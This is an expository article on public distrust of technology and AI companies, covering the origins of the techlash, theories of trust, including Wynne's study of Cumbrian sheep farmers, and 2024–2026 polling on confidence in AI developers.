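# Public distrust of technology companies and the belief that they do not understand the people they affect

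## The claim to be tested, and how the backlash began

Many people do not trust technology companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon, and more recently the developers of artificial intelligence (AI), to act well toward the people their products affect. This distrust is part of the techlash, a broader backlash that also includes hostile news coverage and political pressure. Writers usually date the techlash from about 2017. Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector* reports that trust in the technology sector in the United States fell from 78% in 2012 to 57% in 2021, as measured by the Edelman Trust Barometer, an opinion survey.

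There are many possible explanations: scandals, the sheer size of the companies, politics, fear for jobs. Another is that the people who build technology do not understand the people who have to live with it. This explanation is attractive partly because it comes with a remedy, which is that companies should listen more. It is also several claims rolled into one:

1. Many people distrust technology companies.
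2. Many people think that those who design technology do not understand people like them.
3. The belief that designers do not understand people contributes to the distrust.
4. The distrust changes how people receive AI risk claims (public warnings that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction) and how they feel about regulating the companies.

Each of these claims could be true while another is false. Someone may distrust Facebook because it leaked her data, and never have wondered whether its engineers understand her. Someone else may hold both beliefs for a reason that has little to do with technology, such as a general suspicion of distant and powerful institutions. Or the distrust may come first, when a person learns of a scandal and then concludes that a company that behaves like that can't have understood its customers. It also isn't obvious how distrust should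 affect people's response to claims about AI risk. A person who thinks the companies lie might dismiss their warnings as advertising, or might worry more because liars are building the technology.

### What the terms mean

Trust is the willingness to risk harm from someone because one expects them to act well. In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) similarly defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor them. The model is for two identifiable parties in an organisation, so applying it to millions of people and a corporation stretches it.

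Two of their distinctions still hold in this broader use. Being predictable does not earn trust. Everyone can foresee what a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do, so nobody brings the boss bad news. People can also cooperate with a party they do not trust, for instance because they have no alternative. A person who uses Google every day may have no better option, so usage figures are poor evidence of trust.

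A party is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever people believe about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A fall in trust therefore does not prove misconduct, and a company may have excellent ratings that it does not deserve.

Designers are the people and firms who decide what a product does. They include managers and executives as well as engineers, because an engineer who understands users well may be overruled by a manager with a revenue target. The affected population is everyone whose life a product changes, including people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's software rejects.

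Perceived understanding is a person's belief that designers know and take account of what people like that person need and value. The closest idea in psychology is "felt understanding". *They just don't understand us*, which reports five studies of relations between groups, defines it as the belief that members of another group understand and accept the perspectives of one's own group, including its values and experiences. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) expresses a lack of felt understanding in everyday words as "they don't know what's important to us."

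Felt understanding, the psychologists' idea, requires the other group to accept that a person's view is sincere and makes sense from that person's position, even if they disagree with it. Perceived understanding also requires designers to act on what they know. A person who thinks a company understands her situation exactly but ignores it would score high on felt understanding and low on perceived understanding.

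### Two complaints that sound alike

People who say that technology companies "don't get it" may be making either of two complaints. The knowledge complaint is that designers do not know what people are like or what they need. The motive complaint is that designers know people well enough but put profit or power first.

A streaming company might require customers to phone to cancel their subscriptions because its analysts know that many people who have stopped watching will give up if they have to call. This company knows its customers well and uses that knowledge against them, so the complaint about its motives is fair, but the complaint that it doesn't understand them is false. If the company had instead wanted cancelling to be easy, but built a page that blind customers could not use because nobody on the team had ever tried a screen reader, only the complaint about its knowledge would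 be fair.

The two faults need different solutions. User research, consultation and more varied hiring might well have fixed the page for blind customers. But better research would probably help the company that requires the phone call make that obstacle more effective.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to trust people is to accept being vulnerable to them while relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something. The knowledge complaint casts doubt on a company's competence, or at least the part of competence that consists in knowing whom it is designing for, while the motive complaint casts doubt on its willingness. Either is enough to undermine trust, so distrust of a company does not show which complaint people have in mind. A low score on perceived understanding does not show this either, since designers can fail to take account of people out of ignorance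 or indifference.

### From product launches to scandals

For most of the technology industry's history, the press covered it favorably. Weiss-Blatt (2021), in *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, traces this to the computer magazines of the 1980s and 1990s, whose writers considered explaining and promoting innovations part of their job. In 1996 *Time* put Marc Andreessen of the browser company Netscape on its cover, seated on a throne. Coverage was favorable partly because reporters needed access. A former technology reporter told Weiss-Blatt that companies would shut out journalists who were too negative, at a time when every reporter wanted to get close to the founders. Admiring coverage from those years is therefore weak evidence that the companies deserved admiration.

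Public opinion of technology companies had soured before, after the dot-com crash, and recovered in the mid-2000s with products like the iPhone. An early sign of the present backlash was resentment of the technology economy around San Francisco, which Salon (2013) traced to at least October 2012. The word "tech-lash" was in print by November 2013, when the *Economist* published Woolridge's column *The coming tech-lash*. Woolridge (2013) saw a possible turning point in the multi-million-dollar forest wedding of Facebook's first president, where guests wore Tolkien-inspired costume, and predicted that the technology elite would "join bankers and oilmen in public demonology".

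Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California, had worked in both technology journalism and public relations. In October 2016 she proposed a project on how soft the technology press was, as she recounts in Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash* (2021). But when she analysed a full year of coverage, she found that 2017 was full of scandals and investigations, so she changed the project.

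The resulting study had three parts. She used a media-monitoring tool from MIT and Harvard to track coverage of the big companies across 253,462 articles and blog posts and find when in a year each drew the most attention. She analysed 130 press releases, posts and statements in which companies answered their critics. She also interviewed 13 technology journalists and 5 public relations professionals.

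The change is clearest in the biggest stories about technology companies. In a typical year before the techlash, Weiss-Blatt (2021) explained on a podcast, these were about product launches and business news such as stock-market listings and mergers. She had to search for critical stories. In 2017, which she treats as the turning point, reporters shifted their attention from consumer products to business practices.

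Her account of the causes runs through a series of events:

- In November 2016, after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, BuzzFeed reported that false election stories had outperformed real news on Facebook.
- In February 2017 Susan Fowler published revelations about Uber that came to stand for sexual harassment and discrimination across the industry.
- The WannaCry cyber-attack, and data breaches at companies including Equifax, Yahoo and Uber, alarmed people about the safety of their personal information.
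- Hate speech, extremist content and false reports after the Las Vegas shooting turned attention to what the platforms let through.
- On 1 November 2017 Facebook, Google and Twitter testified before the US Congress as revelations about Russian interference in the election mounted.
- In 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had misused Facebook users' data, widened the worry to privacy and political influence.

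The size of the companies lay behind all of these events and would have drawn scrutiny anyway. Few of the events fit neatly with the complaint that technology companies do not understand the people they affect. Cambridge Analytica, for example, frightened people because of how much a company could know about them.

When Weiss-Blatt asked her interviewees which story had formed the techlash, all of them pointed in some way to Trump's election. She thinks the backlash might have been much smaller had Hillary Clinton won, and one interviewee attributed this to how strongly technology journalists and technology workers opposed Trump. This is a guess about what would have happened, made by people who produced the coverage or tried to shape it. It is still worth taking seriously because it offers a cause of the hostile coverage that does not depend on whether designers understand the people they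 affect. However, Weiss-Blatt found that the election was not enough to explain the shift without the other scandals.

In the quarrel that followed, critics divided between the two complaints. Technology journalists told Techdirt's contributor that the companies had profoundly lacked foresight, which is a version of the knowledge complaint. Other critics made the motive complaint, arguing that the companies had no incentive to change because the trouble lay in their business models. The companies' statements were so alike that Weiss-Blatt could write out their template: they had built something good with good intentions, malicious outsiders had abused it, they were sorry, and they were already working on the problem. In effect, the companies admitted to some blindness in order to deny bad motives, which did not satisfy the critics.

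### How firm the date is

Other studies of news coverage broadly support 2017 as the turning point, with a slower decline in favourable coverage before it. ITIF (2017), a think tank that worries negative coverage leads to unwarranted regulation, found that reporting was largely favourable in the 1980s and early 1990s, then gradually shifted toward technology's ill effects. The study used only 250 articles from three American newspapers, published between 1986 and 2013, so it does not cover the period in dispute.

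A much larger count comes from the researcher Joe Hovde, who scored the words in more than 87,000 articles about Facebook from 2006 to 2018. Pixel Envy's *The Facebook Media Backlash* reports that he found a steady decline in positive sentiment over a decade and a steep rise in negative sentiment from late 2016. The method probably exaggerates the rise because it scored the word "fake" at minus three, so any article about fake news would have counted against Facebook whether or not the writer blamed the company.

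Schwinges, van der Meer and colleagues (2023), in *The watchdog role in the age of Big Tech*, avoided that problem by having people read the articles. Their coders checked 920 stories from two American and two German newspapers for signs of scrutiny, such as a quoted source who criticised the company. An index of four such signs had stayed between about 0.15 and 0.20 before rising to 0.30 in 2018. The researchers sampled only even-numbered years, so the rise could have come at any point after the 2016 articles, including in 2017. They call the press "a tame yet increasingly growling watchdog". Even at 0.30, the average story contained barely more than one of the four signs, and across the whole period over 70% of stories quoted a corporate source.

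Lane, Overbye-Thompson and Gagrčin (2024) used automated analysis to study more than 14,000 American political news stories about social media from 2006 to 2021, and found that the language grew more anxious, angry and moral over time.

This evidence concerns journalists, and other groups did not necessarily follow them. A column in the Taipei Times (2021) noted that from the start of 2018 Google's market value grew by a factor of 2.6 and Facebook's doubled, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 69%. Over the same years, those two firms and Twitter had the worst news sentiment in the index, so investors were evidently judging by financial results rather than press coverage.

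AI has since become a new target of the backlash. The press has offered different explanations, though headlines alone can't show which is right. The headline of WIRED's *Silicon Valley Doesn't Get Why You Hate AI* states the knowledge complaint directly. Tangermann (2026), writing after a Pew Research Center poll in which scepticism about AI crossed a symbolic threshold, emphasises the industry's image in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*.

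### What each kind of evidence can establish

Polls can measure how many people distrust the companies, how many think that designers do not understand them, and whether the two beliefs go together, provided pollsters ask about each belief directly. *They just don't understand us* reports surveys of 5,033 people on Scotland's relations with the United Kingdom and 861 on Britain's with the European Union. Feeling understood by the other side strongly predicted trust, even after the researchers allowed for stereotypes. But this correlation does not show which belief produced the other. To find out, researchers have to change one and measure the effect on the other. In the six studies of *Do you get us?* (2020), they varied whether another group seemed to understand or misunderstand the participants' own. Experiments can test how distrust affects belief in AI risk claims in the same way, by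 varying who issues the warning, though a few minutes in a study are a poor substitute for years of dealing with a company. Case records, such as internal documents and testimony, are the best evidence for telling ignorance from indifference because they can show what designers knew when they made a decision. But products that upset nobody seldom leave such records, so a collection of scandals cannot show how common either fault is.

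## Theories of why people trust or distrust those who design for them

Researchers disagree about how far trust depends on whether the people in charge of a technology understand the people it affects. In some theories this understanding is one of several ingredients of trust, while in others it matters mainly as a sign of something else, such as shared values or respect. According to the deficit model, by contrast, the public distrusts a technology because of its own lack of knowledge.

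### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In the model of Mayer and colleagues, trust depends largely on how a person perceives three qualities in the other party:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that makes someone effective in a particular domain. It does not carry over to other domains, so a company may trust a brilliant analyst with its data but not with its most important customer.
- **Benevolence** is how far the other party seems to want to do good to the person who is trusting them, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".
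- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the person who is trusting them finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs has a principle, but it earns no credit for integrity from people who reject that principle.

A serious lack of any one of these can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee deciding whether to tell a senior manager about a mistake. A capable, honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use the information to help the company even if doing so harmed the employee. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works might tell the wrong person. The model also includes a general propensity to trust, which varies between people and can account for those who are suspicious of every powerful institution.

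The complaint that technology companies don't understand the people they affect is mainly about ability. A woman can believe that Google's engineers are superb at building a search engine but have no idea what her elderly father needs from a phone. If this is why she distrusts the company, it should be able to regain her trust by showing that it has learned what he needs.

Complaints about a company's motives concern its benevolence and integrity. To answer them, the company would have to keep promises when breaking them would be profitable, or give up revenue for its users' sake. Benevolence is hard for a company to demonstrate because treating customers well is usually good business. A law that punishes misconduct might persuade people to use a product without increasing their trust in the company.

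*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested the model in a 14-month study of employees. Introducing an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust in top management, and their perceptions of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the increase. The finding may not extend to technology companies, because the public knows the people who run them far less well than employees know their managers.

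Public trust in companies may depend more on their perceived motives than on their competence. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research by Peters, Covello and McCallum, who found that trust in industry was linked to perceived concern and care, while trust in government was linked to perceived commitment and expertise. A Japanese study later found the same pattern. Perhaps people take a company's technical skill for granted and worry about how the company will use it. But "concern and care" is a loose category, and someone who thinks a company never bothered to learn about her life might well call that a lack of care.

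### Trust in people who share one's values

Most people can't evaluate a nuclear reactor or a pesticide for themselves. The psychologists Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist argued that they instead judge whether the people in charge seem to share their values. If so, they trust those people, and this trust makes the technology look safer and more useful. The shared values have to be salient, meaning that they matter to the person in that situation. A parent judging a pesticide maker might care whether its managers are concerned about children's health, but not how they vote.

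Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted very well with the proposed model, in which shared values lead to trust, and trust affects perceived risks and benefits. But the influence may also run the other way, with people who like nuclear power assuming that its managers share their values.

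Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher later added competence as a separate reason people follow advice. In their version, people judge an adviser's competence by past performance and the adviser's motives by shared values, and each favorable judgment makes them more willing to follow the advice.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this by asking 152 students in London to estimate the annual risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining, using figures from two advisers. One adviser was much more accurate, and the students could learn which one because they saw the correct answers during the first 16 estimates. They also saw a photograph of each adviser and a description of the adviser's values, based on five statements such as "money matters more than most things". The researchers made one adviser agree with the student on all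 five and the other disagree on all five.

The students then made 16 more estimates without seeing the answers. Their reliance averaged about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means relying on both advisers equally and 1 means relying only on the better one. They trusted the better adviser more when that adviser shared their values (F(1,143) = 9.29, p < 0.01). Based on this F value, shared values explained about 6% of the variation left over after the other factors, a modest effect. Accuracy had a separate effect, and shared values raised trust in accurate and inaccurate advisers by about the same amount.

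The values in this experiment had nothing to do with the task. An adviser's opinion of sociability, for example, has no bearing on the dangers of scuba diving. The students also put more trust in advisers of their own sex and age group. So people may trust others for resembling them even when the resemblance is no evidence of trustworthiness. The complaint that designers "don't understand people like me" may therefore sometimes express social distance, regardless of what the designers know.

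The theory's explanation of why people rely on trust has weaker support. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) reported that, among 90 students, trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only when the students felt they knew little about a hazard. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards and could not reproduce this result. People who trusted the authorities saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt well informed (standardised coefficient −0.18) than among those who felt poorly informed (−0.15).

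Pauer and colleagues suggest that people may rely on trust because they lack control rather than knowledge. This explanation would fit technology companies, whose decisions most users cannot influence. But control made only a tiny difference, the analysis was exploratory, and the questions were about authorities. In earlier studies, some of the same researchers found the pattern for trust in authorities but not for trust in industry.

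### The sheep farmers and the scientists

The best-known study of how people judge experts who misunderstand their lives is Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Wynne, a sociologist of science, and his colleagues interviewed hill sheep farmers in England's Lake District about the scientific advice they received after the Chernobyl accident.

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the British uplands. Scientists at first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and the scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the scientists based this estimate on the fact that lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, and on their belief that the soil would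 lock up the fallen caesium and keep it out of new grass.

That belief came from research on lowland clay. Caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass and the contamination continued. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended in 2012.

The scientists had made a mistake about soil. Their practical advice showed that they did not know much about hill farming either:

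- They told farmers to hold on to their lambs until the contamination fell. But hill farms have to sell lambs in late summer and autumn, before the grass runs out. Farmers who waited faced extra costs and then lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.
- They suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little of this grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".
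- They fenced sheep into plots on the hillside to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.
- One official expected levels to fall when the sheep moved on to imported feed, and mentioned straw. A farmer told the interviewers that he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

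The farmers were fairly reserved about the physics but blunt about errors like these. "They think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe," one said. They made the knowledge complaint, that the scientists were arrogant people who did not know the farmers' business and would not admit it. Many also made the motive complaint, accusing the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, and of having known all along that the contamination would last.

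Wynne found that the two accusations reinforced each other, even though the scientists can't have both known and not known. For example, the farmers asked the agriculture ministry for caesium measurements taken on the high hills before Chernobyl. The ministry sent them a document with only later measurements, and then some earlier ones from the coast. The farmers concluded that the ministry was either hiding high readings or had never taken measurements on the hills, and they thought badly of it either way. The two complaints need different remedies, but the same people may hold both, and the same evasive answer can strengthen both.

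Farmers' trust also depended on their past dealings with the authorities. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same area amid official secrecy. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl. When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the fire. The interviewers did not realise at first that this answered their question. The farmers doubted the scientists because the authorities had misled them before. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire.

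Wynne argues that the farmers were defending their identity as specialists, which the scientists threatened by treating their knowledge as worthless. He considers this a deeper explanation than trust. If he is right, people resent experts dismissing what they know, and an expert could get every fact about hill farming right and still cause offence.

### Whether more information would cure the distrust

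The Cumbrian case fits the deficit model poorly. According to that model, the farmers distrusted the scientists because the farmers did not understand the science, and clearer explanations should have won them over. But the scientists were the ones who lacked knowledge of grazing and the behaviour of sheep, and a farmer who knew more about the soil would have trusted the official forecasts less, because they were wrong. Seeing science up close also made the farmers more doubtful. One described a session in which 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the official then measured them again and got the number down to three.

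The same farmers did come to trust some scientists. According to Nisbet, who draws partly on Wynne's earlier work, researchers at a local institute gained a reputation for being independent and open about uncertainty. They lived in the area and understood hill farming. The farmers never stopped distrusting the central ministry. Ignorance of science cannot explain this difference, because the farmers knew equally little about radiation in both cases.

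The case is less conclusive than its fame suggests. In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether it was much more than an ordinary conflict with a local authority, and objected that nobody had interviewed the scientists. That objection is not quite fair, because the 1992 article mentions ecologists who told the interviewers that they had warned the government and been ignored. But Wynne does tell the story mostly from the farmers' side. The experts also turned out to be wrong, so the case can't show how people judge experts who are right.

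It is also unclear how far the result applies to the general public. Collins and Evans's *The Third Wave of Science Studies* re-examined the case using a theory that distinguishes kinds of expertise and sometimes favours more public involvement in technical decisions, sometimes less. The farmers were experts without formal qualifications. Most people who use a social network or a chatbot have no comparable knowledge of how it should work, although they know more about their own lives than its designers do.

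The best evidence for the deficit model comes from large surveys. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science, even after allowing for other differences between them, but the relationship varied from one technology to another.

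Li, Pang and Yu (2026) offer some further support in *scientific, social, ecological rationality and public attitudes toward genetically modified food*. Among 1,020 Chinese city residents, those with a more scientific outlook saw more benefits in genetically modified food, but no less risk. However, the researchers' definition of a scientific outlook includes presuming such food safe until someone proves harm, so the definition may already include some of the favourable attitude it is supposed to explain.

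Knowledge therefore seems to make people slightly more favourable to science in general, but this does not show that it makes them trust the companies that sell the results. In the study by Pauer and colleagues, people who felt better informed about hazards had barely more trust in the authorities (a correlation of 0.06) and tended to see more risk.

### Designers who take themselves as the user

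Designers often know little about the people who will use a product, and many assume that the typical user shares their own tastes, skills and habits. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich called this the "I-methodology". She had argued earlier, in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), that designers build their assumptions about users into the things they make. One of her examples is a solar lighting kit made for Africa. To stop people from damaging the kit, its designers used fixed-length wires and non-standard plugs, which made it hard for people to fit it to their rooms or for local electricians to adapt it.

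Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004), in *Configuring the User as Everybody*, studied the design of two early online "cities" in the Netherlands, one of them Amsterdam's Digital City. The designers wanted to serve everybody, but they relied heavily on their own preferences. Most of them were men with strong technical skills, so the results suited people like them.

Wynne noticed a related fault in the advice scientists gave farmers in Cumbria. The scientists assumed that farms were much alike and that farmers needed confident forecasts, but farms varied even within one valley, and farmers coped with uncertainty every year.

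This research suggests a possible good reason for the public's doubts. Designers who use the I-methodology may have good intentions and still fail the people least like them without noticing. The complaint that designers don't understand the people they affect should then be most accurate when it comes from those people. But these are case studies, which show how the mistake happens and not how often. They also don't show that it causes distrust. Many users don't know who designed a product, and some may be right that its designers don't understand them but believe it for bad reasons.

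### Where the theories disagree

Each explanation implies something different about what would raise trust in a technology company.

| If distrust comes from | Trust should rise when | Evidence against it would be that |
|---|---|---|
| The public's lack of knowledge (the deficit model) | The company explains its technology | People who learn more about the technology trust the company no more than before |
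| Doubts about the company's knowledge of people | The company shows that it knows what people need | People who think the company knows them well distrust it just as much |
| Doubts about its motives | The company gives up profit for its users' sake | Better knowledge of users raises trust even if the company's motives look no better |
| A lack of shared values | Designers seem to care about the same things as users | Trust depends on the company's record, whatever its values |
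| Disrespect for what people know (Wynne) | The company admits uncertainty and acts on people's advice | Taking people's advice leaves their trust unchanged |

Much of the evidence fits several theories at once. The Cumbrian farmers may have trusted the local scientists because they knew about hill farming, because they were honest about uncertainty, or because they were neighbours. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where each would lead them to expect a different result. For instance, a company that gathers more data about its customers should gain trust if people mainly doubt its knowledge, but may well lose trust if they mainly doubt its motives.

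In a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. An experiment could test causes by independently varying a company's apparent knowledge and its apparent motives. Repeated surveys of the same people could show whether they lose trust before or after deciding that a company does not understand them.

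Even a single poll could be informative if it asked separately whether a company knows what people like the respondent need and whether it acts in their interest. If most people who distrust the company answered yes to the first question and no to the second, the company's ignorance could not be their main complaint. But polls can miss distrust that people are reluctant to express. The Cumbrian farmers did not voice their suspicions of Sellafield in media interviews, partly because friends and relatives worked there, and Wynne thought that a more efficient attitude survey could easily have recorded the farmers as "don't knows".

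## Polls on trust in technology and AI companies

Most Americans have little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly. They trust the wider technology industry more. The Edelman Trust Barometer recorded a long fall in trust in the technology sector, but 57% of Americans still trusted it in 2021. No recent poll has found trust in American AI companies close to that level, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on what pollsters ask.

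### How many people distrust AI companies

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% answered "not too much" and 21% answered "none", so 59% had little or no confidence. A quarter had "some", and 8% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit".

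Pew surveys a standing panel, mostly online but partly by telephone. It weights the answers to match the population on many characteristics, including party, how often people use the internet and how they voted in 2024. The sampling error is 1.6 percentage points. Nonresponse is a larger concern, because the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting can't fully correct for the absence of people who refuse surveys because they distrust institutions, so the true level of distrust may be somewhat higher.

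Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a survey called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

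The sample is so large because Anthropic wanted results for each state. YouGov ran 52 surveys, one for each state plus the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, most with a target of about 1,000 people. The large sample reduces the national sampling error to 0.6 points, but it does not make an online panel more representative of the country. The survey covers only internet users, and its weights, unlike Pew's, do not include party or internet use.

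The other 85% includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so it is not the share who distrust AI companies. The question is also about authority, and someone might trust Google to build a safe chatbot but still think it should not decide the future of AI.

People judge executives more harshly. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine people they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% did not trust Elon Musk and 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

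These numbers probably overstate how many young people have a settled view. TechSpot gives Altman's trust rating as 31%, and the other 69% distrust him, which leaves nobody undecided. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) reports that when the polling company Morning Consult let American adults say they had no opinion, 44% did so about OpenAI and 73% about Anthropic. Many of those who said they didn't trust Karp may never have heard of him. Their distrust would be reasonable, but much weaker than the hatred in Wilkins's headline.

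YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, from autumn 2026, reports that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share who "aren't fans" at three in five. That is close to Pew's figure for Americans, although Pew's figure measures lack of confidence rather than dislike.

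### A stable total and a new party gap

When Pew first asked its question about companies, in August 2024, the share of Americans with little or no confidence was also 59%, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. By February 2026, the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, including independents who lean toward each party. Democrats seem to have lost about as much confidence as Republicans gained.

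Other polling confirms that a partisan gap opened. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios (2026) reports that the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, and notes that the White House changed hands in the meantime. In Pew's surveys, confidence in the federal government to regulate AI fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans.

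This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust comes mainly from a failure to understand people. Technology companies can't have become much better at understanding Republicans and much worse at understanding Democrats in 18 months, though Democrats may have come to believe that they did. A simpler explanation is that people judge companies partly by whose side the companies seem to be on, which is roughly what the theory of shared values predicts.

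One result from the Bentley University-Gallup survey, on whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, does not fit the others. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust fell the most among Republicans in the past year, from 41% to 35%, though they are still the most trusting group. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so answers may not follow opinion of AI developers.

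Gallup found that 27% of all Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Morning Consult's daily tracking shows a similar rise and fall. It measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, and averages the results for ten leading AI brands. Laughlin reports that this average rose from 6.2 to about 12 in October 2025 and then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust started low, rose a little and has since lost part of that gain, so it has not collapsed so far.

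Young adults are the exception. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In Morning Consult's data, Generation Z has the lowest net trust in AI brands of any age group, at 4.1, and millennials have the highest, at 17.7.

### More use without more trust

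Americans have meanwhile taken up chatbots quickly. Pew found that the share who use them rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. This probably did not inflate the increase, since the newer question should leave out people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. Morning Consult found a similar rise, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports growing use alongside low trust.

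Some Americans use chatbots despite having little or no confidence in the companies. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in the companies, so at least 8% of adults, or about one chatbot user in six, must be in both groups. The real overlap is probably much larger, because many people who have confidence in the companies must be among the half of adults who don't use chatbots.

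Distrust of a company does not stop people from using its products, which fits Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trusting and cooperating. An employer may require them to. In the US, 38% of workers use chatbots for tasks at work. A person may think a tool reliable enough for a recipe without wanting its maker to have more power. Some exposure to AI is also hard to avoid. In a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults for King's College London in June 2026, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and 42% were deliberately limiting how much they used it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* nonetheless reports that half of Britons use AI every week.

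In the Public Record, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did. Anthropic describes them as disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds say they take up new technology early. They may well have been more trusting before they started using AI, so it is hard to tell whether using it changes a person's trust.

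If use strongly built trust, Pew's confidence figure should have changed when use rose 16 points, but it did not. Something else could have cancelled the effect. Laughlin points out that the downturn in late 2025 coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and of mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. But this does not easily explain why trust has fallen most among adults under 30, when adults under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT. In Britain, where use has also grown, 20% of adults told YouGov in December 2025 that their trust in AI had risen over the past year, 24% that it had fallen, and half that it was unchanged.

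The same figures count against the deficit model. The share of Americans who have heard "a lot" about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 48% in February 2026, without any gain in confidence in the companies. In Gallup's data, the share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over two years, and trust in businesses was falling by the end of that period. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and hearing a lot about AI may mean hearing a lot of bad news, but familiarity alone has evidently not made people more trusting.

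### Why Asian and Western publics differ

Distrust of AI companies is much weaker in most of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing. Net trust in April 2026 was 72.5 in India, 59.6 in Vietnam and 54.8 in Indonesia, but 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in the United Kingdom and 3.0 in Canada. Over the previous year, net trust rose by about 10 points in India and Indonesia and fell slightly in the United States and Canada.

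ChatGPT is the same product from the same American company everywhere, so its designers' behaviour can't explain differences this large between countries. If anything, one might expect Americans to feel best understood by it.

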